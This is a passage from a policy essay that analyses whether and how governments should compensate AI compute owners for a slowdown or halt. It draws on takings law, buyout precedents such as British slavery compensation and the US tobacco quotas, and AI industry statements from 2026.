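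Compensating them for that would be hard to defend. The public would be paying in full for profits that investors themselves thought would probably never arrive. If the slowdown happened because the better models were too dangerous to build, the public would also be paying for the profits expected from building them. And nobody could tell how much of a fall in share prices the slowdown had caused, because prices based on hope can collapse on their own. Shareholders would still feel the loss, whether or not people thought they deserved compensation.

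### What a year's delay adds

AI companies are buying hardware much faster than they write it off, so compensation would cost more the longer governments take to decide. The table shows how the hardware's $730 billion book value would change over one year.

| Growth in hardware purchases over the next year | Book value after a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 82 percent, as in recent years | $1,330 billion | $600 billion |
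| 60 percent | $1,280 billion | $550 billion |
| None | $1,120 billion | $390 billion |

SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* reports that Goldman Sachs expects investment by the largest technology companies to rise from about $750 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027, which roughly matches the 60 percent row. Even if purchases stopped growing today, the bill would rise by more than half, because companies would add $600 billion of new equipment and write off far less. At the recent pace, a year's delay costs about $1.6 billion a day.

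Commitments are growing quickly too. Alphabet's commitments reached more than $1 trillion in October, nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. Each new 20-year lease adds another party that will want compensation if the lease is cancelled.

But waiting is expensive only if the new purchases qualify for compensation. If a government announced a cut-off date today and closed the data centres a year later, it would owe nothing for anything bought in between. The book value of the old hardware would fall from $730 billion to about $570 billion in that year, and to about $410 billion after two years. Advance notice would therefore save the public hundreds of billions of dollars, if the next two years of AI development were safe enough to allow.

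### Could the United States afford it?

Germany's payments to its nuclear and lignite companies offer little guidance for compensation on this scale. They will total at most €6.8 billion, about 0.15 percent of Germany's annual output. Compensation for the US part of a full closure would be $961 billion, about 3 percent of annual US output, or about 20 times as much relative to the size of the economy.

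The government could still afford this. The United States spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so a single payment of $961 billion would be roughly 14 percent of a year's spending. If the government borrowed the money and repaid it over 20 years at 4 percent interest, every $100 billion would cost about $7.4 billion a year. The older estimate of $683 billion would then cost about $50 billion a year, and the full $961 billion would cost $71 billion, or 1 percent of the budget. Compensating owners for a ban on large training runs would cost $14 billion a year. But the government already runs large deficits, and it would be paying for 20 years for equipment that wears out in six.

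Some of the compensation would come back as tax. US law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable income at once, even though their published accounts spread it over several years. A company may have already deducted the full price of chips that it still carries on its books at billions of dollars. It would normally owe the 21 percent corporate tax on compensation for those chips, unless it reinvested the money in similar property. The tax on compensation for the US share of the hardware could be as much as $110 billion.

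If compensation were based on share prices instead, repaying $20 trillion over 20 years would take about $1.5 trillion a year. That is more than a fifth of all federal spending, and no legislature would agree to it.

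## Does the prospect of compensation encourage overbuilding?

The cost estimates so far take the amount of AI compute as given. But how much companies build depends partly on what they think would happen if a government stopped them. If they expect the public to compensate them, they will build some data centres that would otherwise look too risky, and the public will then owe more.

### Why full repayment makes bad projects worth building

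Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and returns $115 million if its owner can run it. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance the government will halt it before it runs, in which case it returns nothing. Its expected return is 80 percent of $115 million, or $92 million, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth building.

Now suppose the government promises to repay the cost of any site it halts. The owner can then expect another $20 million, which is 20 percent of the $100 million cost. This raises the expected return to $112 million, so the owner builds, even though the promise has not made the site any more useful. Taxpayers expect to lose $20 million and the owner expects to gain $12 million, leaving an expected net loss of $8 million.

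Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, made this argument about land that a government might need for a public project. They found that full compensation is inefficient and that paying nothing is efficient, as long as the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, give a simple version in which the owner chooses how much to invest. The owner keeps investing until:

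**(1 − p) × V′ + p × C′ = 1**

Here p is the chance of a halt, V′ is what one more dollar of investment adds to the site's value if it runs, and C′ is what that dollar adds to the compensation. Compensation only moves money between people, so the best level of investment for society is where the first term alone equals 1. The owner will choose that level only if C′ is zero, that is, if investing more does not raise the payment.

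Paying nothing meets this condition, and so does paying any fixed sum. Suppose the government promises the owner of a plot $50 million if it halts AI development, whether or not the plot has a data centre. The promise is worth $10 million to the owner either way. Building would still cost $100 million and add only $92 million, so the owner leaves the plot empty. A government could hardly offer this to everyone who owns a plot, but it could come close by basing payments on what each owner had on some past date, since owners can't change what they had then.

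The next table shows how much the $100 million site would have to return, if it ran, to be worth building.

| Chance of a halt | No payment | Half the cost repaid | Full cost repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $105 million | $103 million | $100 million |
| 20% | $125 million | $113 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $150 million | $100 million |

Owners who expect full repayment build as if a halt were impossible. The effect is small while a halt is unlikely but becomes large as the odds rise. Hopes of compensation have probably contributed very little to the present AI boom, since hardly anyone has proposed it. If investors see a 20 percent chance of a halt and a 10 percent chance of being paid if one happens, the prospect of payment raises the site's expected return only from $92 million to $94 million. Overbuilding would become a problem once a government began to talk seriously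 about paying.

The law professor Louis Kaplow applied the same reasoning to nearly every kind of legal change. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other uncertainty, which investors normally have to manage themselves. He restated the argument in *Transition Policy* (2003), comparing this uncertainty to the risk of flooding. People who expect disaster relief build too much on flood plains. Private insurance avoids this if the premium rises with the value of the building, because the owner then pays for the extra risk in advance.

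Kaplow's example of a product that may turn out to be harmful is closer to AI. The fear of an uncompensated ban discourages investment more when harm is more likely, which is what society should want. Kaplow also thinks large companies rarely need protection from such risks, because their many shareholders can spread them. This is less convincing for AI than for most industries, because a few technology companies make up so much of the US stock market that even diversified investors could lose a lot.

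### When paying owners makes sense

In the land model, whatever the owner built is worthless once the government acts. That is true of a house in the path of a new road and of a data centre that the government switches off, but not of a data centre that the government takes over and keeps running. In that case, the $100 million site would produce $115 million whoever ran it, so it would be worth building. Without the prospect of compensation for a takeover, though, the owner would expect to receive only $92 million and wouldn't build, so compensation here corrects underinvestment.

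Kaplow similarly argues that fear of the government seizing dangerous assets is good because people acquire fewer of them, whereas fear of it seizing all capital leads people to produce less of everything. Miceli and Segerson see no substantive economic difference between seizing property and regulating it, but a seized chip can keep working, unlike a banned one. It therefore makes some economic sense, for AI, that US law requires the government to pay for what it takes over but usually not for what it restricts.

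Blume and colleagues allowed one exception to their result, for governments with "fiscal illusion", which count the costs in their budgets and ignore the costs to owners. Such a government might order a halt that would prevent $60 million of expected harm but destroy a site worth $115 million, unless it had to pay the owner that $115 million.

Kaplow replies that the benefits of a halt don't appear in the budget either. A government that paid for every halt and earned nothing from the disasters it prevented would act too rarely. A government's decision depends on whose losses politicians notice, and a few people with a lot to lose usually organise better than millions who would each gain a little. The owners of AI compute are few and rich, while a halt might protect nearly everyone. So the US government seems more likely to give these owners' losses too much weight than to ignore them. A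 small, unpopular or foreign company has more reason to worry that its losses will be ignored.

Miceli and Segerson suggest paying full compensation only when the government acted without good reason. This would restrain a careless government without encouraging overbuilding, since owners could not count on being paid for a justified halt. For AI, though, a judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe had been.

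Refusing to compensate owners can also make them build sooner. Suppose a company would make $10 million by building now, or $12 million by waiting for better chips, but there is a 20 percent chance that the government will ban new sites in the meantime. Without compensation, waiting is worth only $9.6 million on average, so the company builds now. Landowners do the same when they cut down a forest before anyone finds an endangered species in it.

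This works only if building early lets the owner escape the rule. A cap on new chips would allow that, because companies could keep the chips they already owned, and those chips might gain value. Paying the company in the example just over $2 million for the lost chance to build would persuade it to wait, but then anyone with a business plan could ask for money. Making the cap take effect on the day the government announces it would be simpler.

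A complete halt would close both old and new sites, so nobody could escape it by building early. A developer might still rush out its next model to earn money before the halt. Repaying the cost of its chips would do little to prevent this if the developer hoped to earn many times that amount.

### Building that puts other people at risk

The house in the land model harms nobody. If the $100 million data centre also imposes $10 million of expected harm on other people while it runs, its expected value to society falls from $92 million to $84 million, and it would have to return $135 million to be worth building for society. An owner who expects no compensation will build it if it returns $125 million, and one who expects full repayment will build it if it returns $100 million. Refusing compensation is therefore not enough to prevent overbuilding, because the owner would also have to bear the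 cost of the harm. Kaplow argues that new rules should sometimes cover harm already done, so that producers look for dangers before regulators find them.

AI may also bring benefits that chip owners can't charge for, such as faster medical research, and these would justify more building. Anyone who wants a halt presumably thinks the harms are larger.

In the model, owners also can't influence the chance of a halt. But if a government considers the value of what it would close, owners can make a halt less likely by building more. An owner who expects no payment has a strong reason to make hospitals and banks depend on its data centre, because that makes it hard to switch off. Owners who expect full payment for whatever exists can also deter a halt by building, because each new site makes a halt more expensive for the government. Miceli and Segerson show that a payment can remove both incentives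 if it is fixed at the value the site would have had with the right amount of investment. Nobody knows that figure for AI, but owners at least can't change a payment based on a past date.

### Did German investors expect to be paid?

The prospect of compensation can encourage overbuilding only if investors expect compensation before any law promises it. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, tested whether investors do, using share prices from 2015, when Germany proposed a charge on emissions from old coal plants and then replaced it with the paid lignite reserve. Doubts soon arose about whether EU state aid rules allowed the payment.

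The researchers calculated that the charge would have cut RWE's profits by 18 percent, so its shareholders had good reason to be alarmed. For each announcement, the researchers used the previous 90 trading days to estimate how a company's shares normally moved with the German market, then measured how far the shares departed from this pattern over five days. The table shows the average departure for each kind of news.

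| News | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| The government plans a charge | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| It will pay for a reserve instead | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| The payment may be illegal | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row are statistically significant. Trading in electricity futures jumped when the original plan was announced, so the news did surprise people. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that shareholders stayed calm because they expected compensation from the start. The researchers call such payments "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", since a government that disappoints investors who expect compensation may cause a financial shock.

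The pattern depends on two short periods. In August, RWE had published disappointing results the day before the bad news, and its fall looks much smaller after correcting for this. E.ON's shares didn't move that week. In September, E.ON fell by 22 percent and RWE by 15 percent, even though old lignite plants made up only 8 percent of E.ON's capacity, compared with 31 percent of RWE's, and none of E.ON's plants were due to enter the reserve.

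A few days earlier, the press had reported that energy companies had set aside too little money to clean up their nuclear plants. Sen and von Schickfus checked whether this news explained the fall by looking at EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants that the policy would affect. They found no significant drop in its share price. But public bodies own almost all of EnBW's shares, so its price is a poor guide to what investors thought. RWE's estimated loss of about €2 billion was also more than the €1.6 billion that all the owners in the reserve were due to receive in total. Investors may have feared that the charge would return, but the nuclear clean-up costs could explain a good part of the fall.

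The study is moderate evidence that shareholders expected compensation. It can't show that this expectation led to more building, since the plants were already decades old.

### Factories that made more waste to be paid for destroying it

There is better evidence that payments can change what companies produce. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of CO2. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 and sold the credits to buyers in richer countries.

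The credits could be worth more than the product. The Öko-Institut (2004) calculated that at $5 a credit, a factory with a 4 percent waste rate would earn $2.11 from credits for every kilogram of refrigerant it made, after paying to destroy the waste gas. The refrigerant cost $1.70 a kilogram to make, so the factory could have made a profit without charging for it.

The UN saw the danger and set limits. A factory could earn credits only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. It could earn them on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-producing year of that period. The waste rate used to calculate the credits was capped at 3 percent, or at the factory's own lowest yearly rate if that was lower.

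Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports from these projects. Most factories kept their waste rate at or just above the highest level that earned credits, although their rates had varied much more before. Two factories used up their yearly quota early, and their waste rates fell well below the limit until they could earn credits again. Another made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its quota, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

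The scheme's own technical advisers, the CDM Meth Panel, counted twelve factories that stopped production at the limit (*Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*). They pointed out that waste rates also depend on a factory's equipment and workload, and that waste uses up the owner's raw materials. Those factors can't easily explain why production restarted with the crediting year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concluded that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the factories made.

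Russian factories earned credits under a parallel scheme with much weaker oversight. Three of the four factories in one study lost their safeguards, and the fourth never had any. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one of them raised its waste rate for another greenhouse gas, SF6, from 2 percent to 16.9 percent after it began claiming credits.

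These factories could change their output within days and knew they would be paid. A single payment for an AI halt that may never happen would encourage overbuilding less. Paying owners every year to keep chips on standby would be much closer to the UN scheme. If the government paid $3,000 a year for each idle chip and an old chip cost $5,000, a company could buy old chips, leave them switched off, and make a profit within two years.

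The limits helped, since factories could not earn more by expanding indefinitely. But they also gave owners a strong reason to keep old factories running, because new ones earned nothing. In 2011 the UN cut the number of credits for destroying HFC-23 by two thirds, according to the campaign group EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011).

### Why AI compute is a harder case

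Most German lignite plants were already old when compensation for their owners was first proposed, so the payments could hardly have encouraged construction. AI compute, by contrast, is nearly all new. If spending continues at its recent pace, machines that nobody has bought yet will make up more than half the value of the hardware a government might have to pay for a year from now.

A promise of payment could also attract companies that want the compensation more than the business. The data centre in the first section had a book value of $6.67 billion after two years and, in the worse case, a market value of $4 billion. If the government promised to pay book value and there were a 20 percent chance of a halt, the site would be worth about $4.5 billion to a speculator. Owners would have a reason to keep obsolete chips plugged in, as the refrigerant makers kept old factories open. A government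 could prevent both by paying the lower of book value and market value.

Some owners would hold out for more. Suppose ten companies each own compute worth $50 billion, and a complete halt is worth $1 trillion to the public. Once nine have sold for a total of $450 billion, the tenth can ask for almost $1 trillion, because the halt fails without it. Each company would therefore rather wait for the others to sell first. Someone assembling land for a shopping centre can avoid this problem by buying through agents who hide the buyer's identity, but a government can't easily buy out an industry in secret. Economists consider this holdout problem the main justification for compulsory purchase, in which owners can't raise the price by refusing to sell.

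A government that uses compulsory purchase still has to decide what to pay. Miceli and Segerson note that the market price is too low for most owners who haven't sold, since they would have sold if they valued the property less. Many Canadian jurisdictions used to pay the property's "value to the owner" instead, but stopped because owners could exaggerate that value. An AI developer could exaggerate it even more easily by claiming that a secret model depended on the site.

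The economist Benjamin Hermalin has proposed letting owners keep their property if they pay the government what the public would gain by taking it. The government then doesn't need to know what the property is worth to its owners. But the government would need to put a price on the danger from AI, and no company could afford to pay for a catastrophe.

### Cut-off dates and smaller payments

A new rule can only change decisions that companies have not yet made. To prevent overbuilding, a government would have had to announce a cut-off date, a limit on payments or an insurance premium before the boom. It is too late to do that for the hardware and buildings that owners already have, but a rule announced now could still affect next year's purchases, which will probably be larger than any earlier year's.

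An early cut-off date is the best of these remedies because it comes closest to a fixed payment. A company that buys chips after the date gets no compensation if a halt comes, so it faces the original expected return of $92 million and doesn't build. The cut-off has to apply from the day of the announcement. If the government gave companies until the following June, they would rush to buy before then.

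The government would also have to keep to the cut-off date. If half the country's AI compute dated from after the cut-off, and a halt threatened its owners and their banks with bankruptcy, the government would be under great pressure to pay the owners anyway. Sen and von Schickfus recommend that governments commit early and credibly on whether a policy will include compensation. Putting the date in a law would help, because a later government could then abandon it only by openly changing the law. The law should say only that later purchases don't qualify. If it also promised to pay for earlier ones, it might create a right to compensation that owners didn't have before.

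Paying less than cost also reduces overbuilding. In the original example, the owner won't build if the government repays less than $40 million of the $100 million. Miceli and Segerson describe a model in which partial payment best balances the risk that owners build too much against the risk that the government takes too much. German law already allows partial payment, since the Constitutional Court accepted less than full value for the nuclear plants.

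Partial compensation can still encourage overbuilding if it fully protects lenders. The bank in the first section lent $6 billion towards a $10 billion site. If the government repaid 60 percent of the cost and the bank were paid first, the bank would lose nothing in an early halt, and would lend as if a halt were impossible. Lenders' caution is one of the main limits on building, so they should have to share the loss.

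### Falling offers, auctions and clawback

A government can still introduce other remedies after companies have built, because they affect how owners give up their existing sites. One is to offer compensation that falls each year, which encourages owners to close early. For AI chips, the offer would have to fall fast. The site with a market value of $4 billion will earn $2 billion in the next year. If the government offers $4.5 billion now, the owner will do better to wait unless next year's offer is below about $2.95 billion, a drop of more than a third. The schedule also needs to end in compulsory closure, or owners of profitable sites will ignore it.

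Auctions can reveal what owners would accept, but Germany's hard-coal auctions produced low prices only while enough owners competed. Auctions could work for AI if the government wanted to retire, say, a third of all compute and many smaller cloud companies took part. They would not work for a complete halt, because every owner would know that the government had to accept its bid. Regular auctions could also encourage companies to build sites to sell them, unless the government admitted only sites built before a cut-off date.

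With clawback, an owner has to return the money if it turns out to have been too much, whether because the owner spent it on new chips, the slowdown ended and the site reopened, or the site would have failed anyway. A government could also take back some of what companies gain when a cap makes their remaining chips scarcer. Kaplow argues that gains from a new rule usually deserve the same treatment as losses, so a government that compensates for losses should be ready to tax gains.

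The government doesn't have to announce clawback before the boom, but it does have to set the terms before the first payment. Recovering money from a bankrupt company is difficult, so it would be safer to pay in instalments and stop if the conditions change, much as Germany does under its formula for LEAG. Clawback is a weak defence against overbuilding, because the government would have to prove that a company built a site to get the payment.

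### An insurance fund paid by the industry

An insurance fund could allow full compensation without encouraging overbuilding. If the owner of the $100 million site has to pay a $20 million premium for a 20 percent chance of receiving $100 million, the expected return falls from $112 million back to $92 million, and the owner doesn't build. More generally, Miceli (2007) shows in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that if owners at risk pay for the compensation through a tax on the value of their property, the tax discourages as much investment as the compensation encourages. If ordinary taxpayers covered the cost instead, the incentive to overbuild would return.

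Insuring against a halt is difficult because it would hit every owner at once, whereas a fire usually hits one. Suppose owners have $1 trillion of compute and pay 5 percent of its value into a fund each year. After three years the fund would hold $150 billion, or 15 percent of what it might owe. No private insurer could pay a claim of $1 trillion, so although Kaplow generally prefers private insurers to government relief, the government would have to guarantee the remaining $850 billion. It would at least have charged the owners for the risk.

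Nobody knows the right premium, because there are no past AI halts from which to estimate the odds. Companies would also lobby for a low premium. If the true chance of a halt were 5 percent a year and the premium only 1 percent of the insured value, four fifths of the cover's expected cost would be a subsidy.

The government could limit the lobbying by making the insurance voluntary and paying nothing to companies that decline it. An owner who thinks a halt is very unlikely could save the premium, but would have a weak case for public money later. The government would also have to cap the insured amount at what the owner had paid for the site, because an owner who thought the premium too low would otherwise insure the site for far more than it was worth.

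Unlike a cut-off date, a fund could cover existing sites, because the halt it insures against has not happened yet. But it would have to start while a halt seemed fairly unlikely, because once companies expected one within months, a fair premium would be nearly as large as the payout.

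## Does paying incumbents win political support for a slowdown?

US law would rarely require compensating owners of AI compute for a slowdown, so the main reason to pay them would be political, since they might otherwise block the legislation. Buyouts have overcome this kind of opposition before, but mostly from owners whose assets were already losing value. AI companies expect their assets to be worth far more in the future, and the developers among them say they need a rule that binds their competitors.

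### The argument, step by step

The economist Nicholas Kaldor set out the basic idea in 1939. His example was the Corn Laws, British tariffs that kept grain prices high for the benefit of landowners. Abolishing them would save bread buyers more than it cost landowners, so a tax on the buyers could compensate the landowners in full and still leave everyone else better off. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, call such a payment a public buyout. For an AI slowdown, the argument has four premises:

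1. The losses would fall on a few well-organised owners.
2. The gains would go to so many people that few of them would fight for a slowdown.
3. The owners could therefore block the law.
4. Paying the owners would cost the public less than fighting them.

The few companies that own much of the world's AI compute would not be the only losers from a slowdown. Millions of people hold shares in them through pension funds, and compensation at book value would cover only a fraction of what those shares might lose. The owners also disagree with each other, since a cap on new chips would hurt Nvidia but could make a cloud company's existing chips more valuable.

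The gains from a slowdown may not be as thinly spread as the argument assumes. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Banks that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks could be in a similar position to the coastal property owners, although many of them also want better AI. Green later argued that governments do too much for the owners of fossil assets. Her book *Existential Politics* proposes using tax, finance and trade rules to constrain those owners and to create new ones who profit from clean energy.

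Organised owners also lose more often than the argument suggests. Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 without buying out the landowners. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, a summary of his book *Dealing with Losers* (2014), the law professor Michael Trebilcock points out that governments have deregulated many industries since the 1980s and greatly expanded environmental and safety rules, often against the wishes of concentrated interests. He still thinks reformers usually have to soften the losses, but they can do this without cash by phasing a rule in or exempting what people already own. An excerpt from the book in Policy Options gives the example of fuel-efficiency standards, which typically apply only to new cars. A cap on new AI chips would similarly exempt existing ones.

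Whether paying is cheaper than fighting depends on how much the payment improves the law's chances. If B is the value of the slowdown to the public, C the cost of compensation, p₁ the chance that the law passes with payment and p₀ the chance that it passes without, then paying is worthwhile if:

**p₁ × (B − C) > p₀ × B**

Suppose a ban on large training runs is worth $1 trillion to the public and compensation costs $200 billion, close to the earlier estimate for the United States. Compensation is then worthwhile only if it raises the odds of a ban by more than a quarter, for example from 40 percent to over 50 percent. If compensation costs $500 billion, it has to more than double the odds.

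Compensation can also leave opponents stronger than a ban without compensation would. Colgan and colleagues argue that owners who lose their assets also lose the basis of their political power. An owner who receives a large payment keeps much of that power and could spend some of the money trying to get the law repealed.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

In 1833 Britain agreed to pay slave owners in its colonies £20 million, almost 40 percent of the government's budget. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing. The Slavery Abolition Act at first freed only children under six and required everyone else to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without pay, until 1838 or 1840.

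The government first proposed lending the slave owners £15 million, but within weeks their lobby had secured a £20 million gift instead. This was still less than half of what officials thought the enslaved people were worth, about £45 million. Taxpayers bore the cost, and the Treasury didn't finish repaying the debt until 2015.

Trebilcock thinks Britain had to pay slave owners in order to abolish slavery in its colonies. Plantation owners had many allies in the House of Lords, which could block the law, and William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted compensation for that reason. But Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807 without compensating the traders. By 1833 electoral reform had cost the planters many of their seats in the Commons, a huge revolt in Jamaica had made slavery look harder to sustain, and more than a million people had signed petitions against it. Abolition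 would probably have come without payment, though perhaps after a delay of years that would have mattered enormously to the people who were enslaved.

The slave owners did not get the full term of apprenticeship that Parliament had promised them. Abolitionists campaigned against it, and the colonies ended it for everyone in 1838, two years early for field workers. Few people would now regret that broken promise, but owners in later buyouts have had good reason to ask for payment before giving anything up.

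The United States tried the same approach and failed. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they gradually abolished slavery. He calculated that paying $400 for every enslaved person in Delaware would cost less than half a day of the Civil War. None of those states accepted, because the owners expected to keep the people they enslaved and many cared about more than the money. They refused even though payment was far cheaper than the war, as the argument for buyouts requires.

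### The US tobacco buyout

From 1938, the US government supported tobacco prices by limiting how much farmers could sell. Each pound sold required quota, and many quota owners rented theirs to farmers instead of farming themselves. By the early 2000s, the government had cut quotas by about half in a few years because Americans were smoking less and cigarette makers were buying cheaper tobacco abroad.

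Congress ended the system in 2004. Over ten yearly instalments, quota owners received a total of $7 per pound of quota, and active growers, including those who rented quota from others, received $3. Tobacco companies funded the payments, which came to nearly $10 billion, through a levy based on their market share.

Payment was probably necessary to end the tobacco quotas in 2004, because members of Congress from tobacco states had defended them for decades. But the quotas were already shrinking, and many owners had asked for the buyout because they expected further cuts to leave them with even less.

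The buyout also did not restrict tobacco. Growers could now plant as much as they liked, and although the number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, output fell by only about a tenth. The Senate had voted to combine the payment with federal regulation of cigarettes, which health groups wanted. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the payment but dropped the regulation, which Congress did not pass until 2009. Supporters of an AI slowdown could lose the limits they bargained for in the same way, unless the law made each payment conditional on the owner's chips coming under those limits.

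Other farm buyouts have failed because of their upfront cost. In 1985 two senators proposed replacing US crop subsidies with temporary payments to farmers, at a cost of $51 billion over the first three years. According to Arel-Bundock and Pelc, Republicans rejected the proposal as too expensive, and the existing programme went on to cost $25.8 billion in a single year.

A Canadian buyout worked better. After Canada signed a free-trade agreement with the United States in 1988, it offered wine growers $8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines. Growers accepted the offer for over 70 percent of vineyards in British Columbia. The buyout quieted the main opponents of free trade in wine, and the better vineyards survived without protection. But these growers, like the tobacco growers, already faced a worse future.

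Owners compare a buyout payment with what their asset could still earn, so owners of growing assets are harder to buy out than owners of declining ones. The owner of the Onyx coal plant in Rotterdam, for example, lost interest in a Dutch buyout as soon as power prices rose. AI companies would be easier to buy out after a crash, but a payment then would be hard to distinguish from a rescue.

### Would voters accept it?

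Arel-Bundock and Pelc surveyed 6,000 American adults in three rounds. They described a plan to close the country's coal plants for $80 billion in compensation, and told respondents that coal caused $309 billion a year in health costs. Some read that the money would go to coal companies, and others that it would go to coal workers. Among those who took a side, 61 percent supported the plan. Just over half supported a similar plan to compensate the tax-software industry, which lobbies against simpler tax returns.

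Support for the coal plan was about 0.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the money went to workers. Support for the coal plan, but not the tax plan, fell when respondents were warned that payment would encourage other industries to hold out. The main objection was moral, as many people did not want to reward a group for blocking a useful reform. Respondents who supported these buyouts also tended to support ending a civil war by letting a foreign dictator retire safely in Switzerland, a deal that involves the same moral discomfort but no payment to an industry.

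These results probably overstate the support an AI buyout would get. Respondents read that the health costs were certain and far larger than the payment, and that some people thought compensation was the only way to close the plants. Americans disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world.

The same surveys suggest that owners would be right to distrust a promise of payment. Most respondents did not oppose cancelling the compensation once the reform had passed, and the reform's strongest supporters were the most willing to cancel it. In 2016, Alberta, Canada, promised money to close or convert its coal plants and support their workers, which it planned to fund with a carbon tax. A new government scrapped the tax and left workers unsure whether they would receive the support. An AI company would therefore want its money up front or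 a contract that courts would enforce, but a government worried about overbuilding would prefer to pay in instalments and keep the right to stop paying.

Paying workers and regions is not always popular either. In a study of public opinion in the United States and India, *Creating Climate Coalitions*, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) found that people in coal regions preferred compensation aimed at those who would lose their livelihoods, while the general public preferred broader benefits, such as subsidies for green technology. In a related summary, Tingley links the strong views in coal communities to a fear of losing their collective identity, and warns that compensation could polarise voters. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) notes that such schemes often draw protests.

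The best evidence from an actual election comes from Spain. In 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's coal mines, with early retirement for older miners and investment in their regions. At the next election, in 2019, the Socialist vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in coal-mining towns than elsewhere, according to Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023) in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*. Interviews and further tests suggested that the unions' support for the agreement explained the gain, according to *Political costs of phasing out coal may be fewer than expected*.

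The effect is small and comes from one election, but a government closing its voters' mines would have done well just to avoid losing votes. But Spanish coal was already unprofitable, and the researchers caution that such agreements are harder to reach in a profitable industry.

A finished data centre employs few people, so paying its workers would be cheap but would win few votes. Construction unions and local governments have more to lose. If a $10 billion data centre pays its town $30 million a year in property tax, replacing that income for five years would cost $150 million, or 1.5 percent of the construction cost. Voters would probably accept paying the town more readily than paying the owner, but it would do nothing to satisfy the owner.

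### What AI companies said in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who would themselves have to slow down, signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, so they wanted "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

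OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a rough count that put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signers were a small minority at each company but included many senior people, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter badly understated the danger.

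On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. Day (2026) reports in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access to his company, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". According to Parekh, the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed. They also faced pressures other than money. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that days earlier an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

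Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. A few weeks earlier he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, but in September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). When CBS asked him about slowing down, he said "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product.

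What each company sells may explain only part of this split. Nvidia profits from every new chip, whichever developer buys it, and a cap on new chips could cost it about $160 billion of gross profit a year. But the leaders of Microsoft and xAI supported Amodei, even though both companies own a great deal of AI compute. Huang may also believe what he says about the risk.

The developers may support little beyond mild measures. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His plan covers every leading US company so that none falls behind by being careful, and it might need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back. Including every company and granting the exemption would cost the government very little. But Amodei opposes a halt, which would destroy much of his company's value,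 and the other leaders' statements in September don't commit them to one.

### Who would need paying?

For a moderate slowdown, the companies whose opposition money could reduce are therefore more likely to be suppliers, landlords and lenders than AI developers.

| Group | What might win its support | Would cash help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A rule that binds their competitors | Little, because investors are betting on future models |
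| Cloud companies | Permission to keep renting out existing chips | Somewhat |
| Chip makers | Continued sales for permitted uses | Only if it replaced years of profit |
| Landlords | A new tenant, or continued rent | Yes |
| Lenders | Repayment of their loans | Yes, more than for anyone else |

Lenders would be the easiest to satisfy because they have no share in the profits of future AI. In the first section's example, $5 billion would fully compensate the bank, but the site's owner might value the same building at several times its cost because of the profits a better model could bring in there. Banks and investment firms may become more important opponents of a slowdown as they lend more. Nvidia is working with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others to help finance AI infrastructure, according to 龙 in *黄仁勋发声*.

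A government could keep banks cautious about new loans by covering only part of each loan and only loans made before a cut-off date. It would then win less support from the banks that lent most recently, which might have the most to lose.

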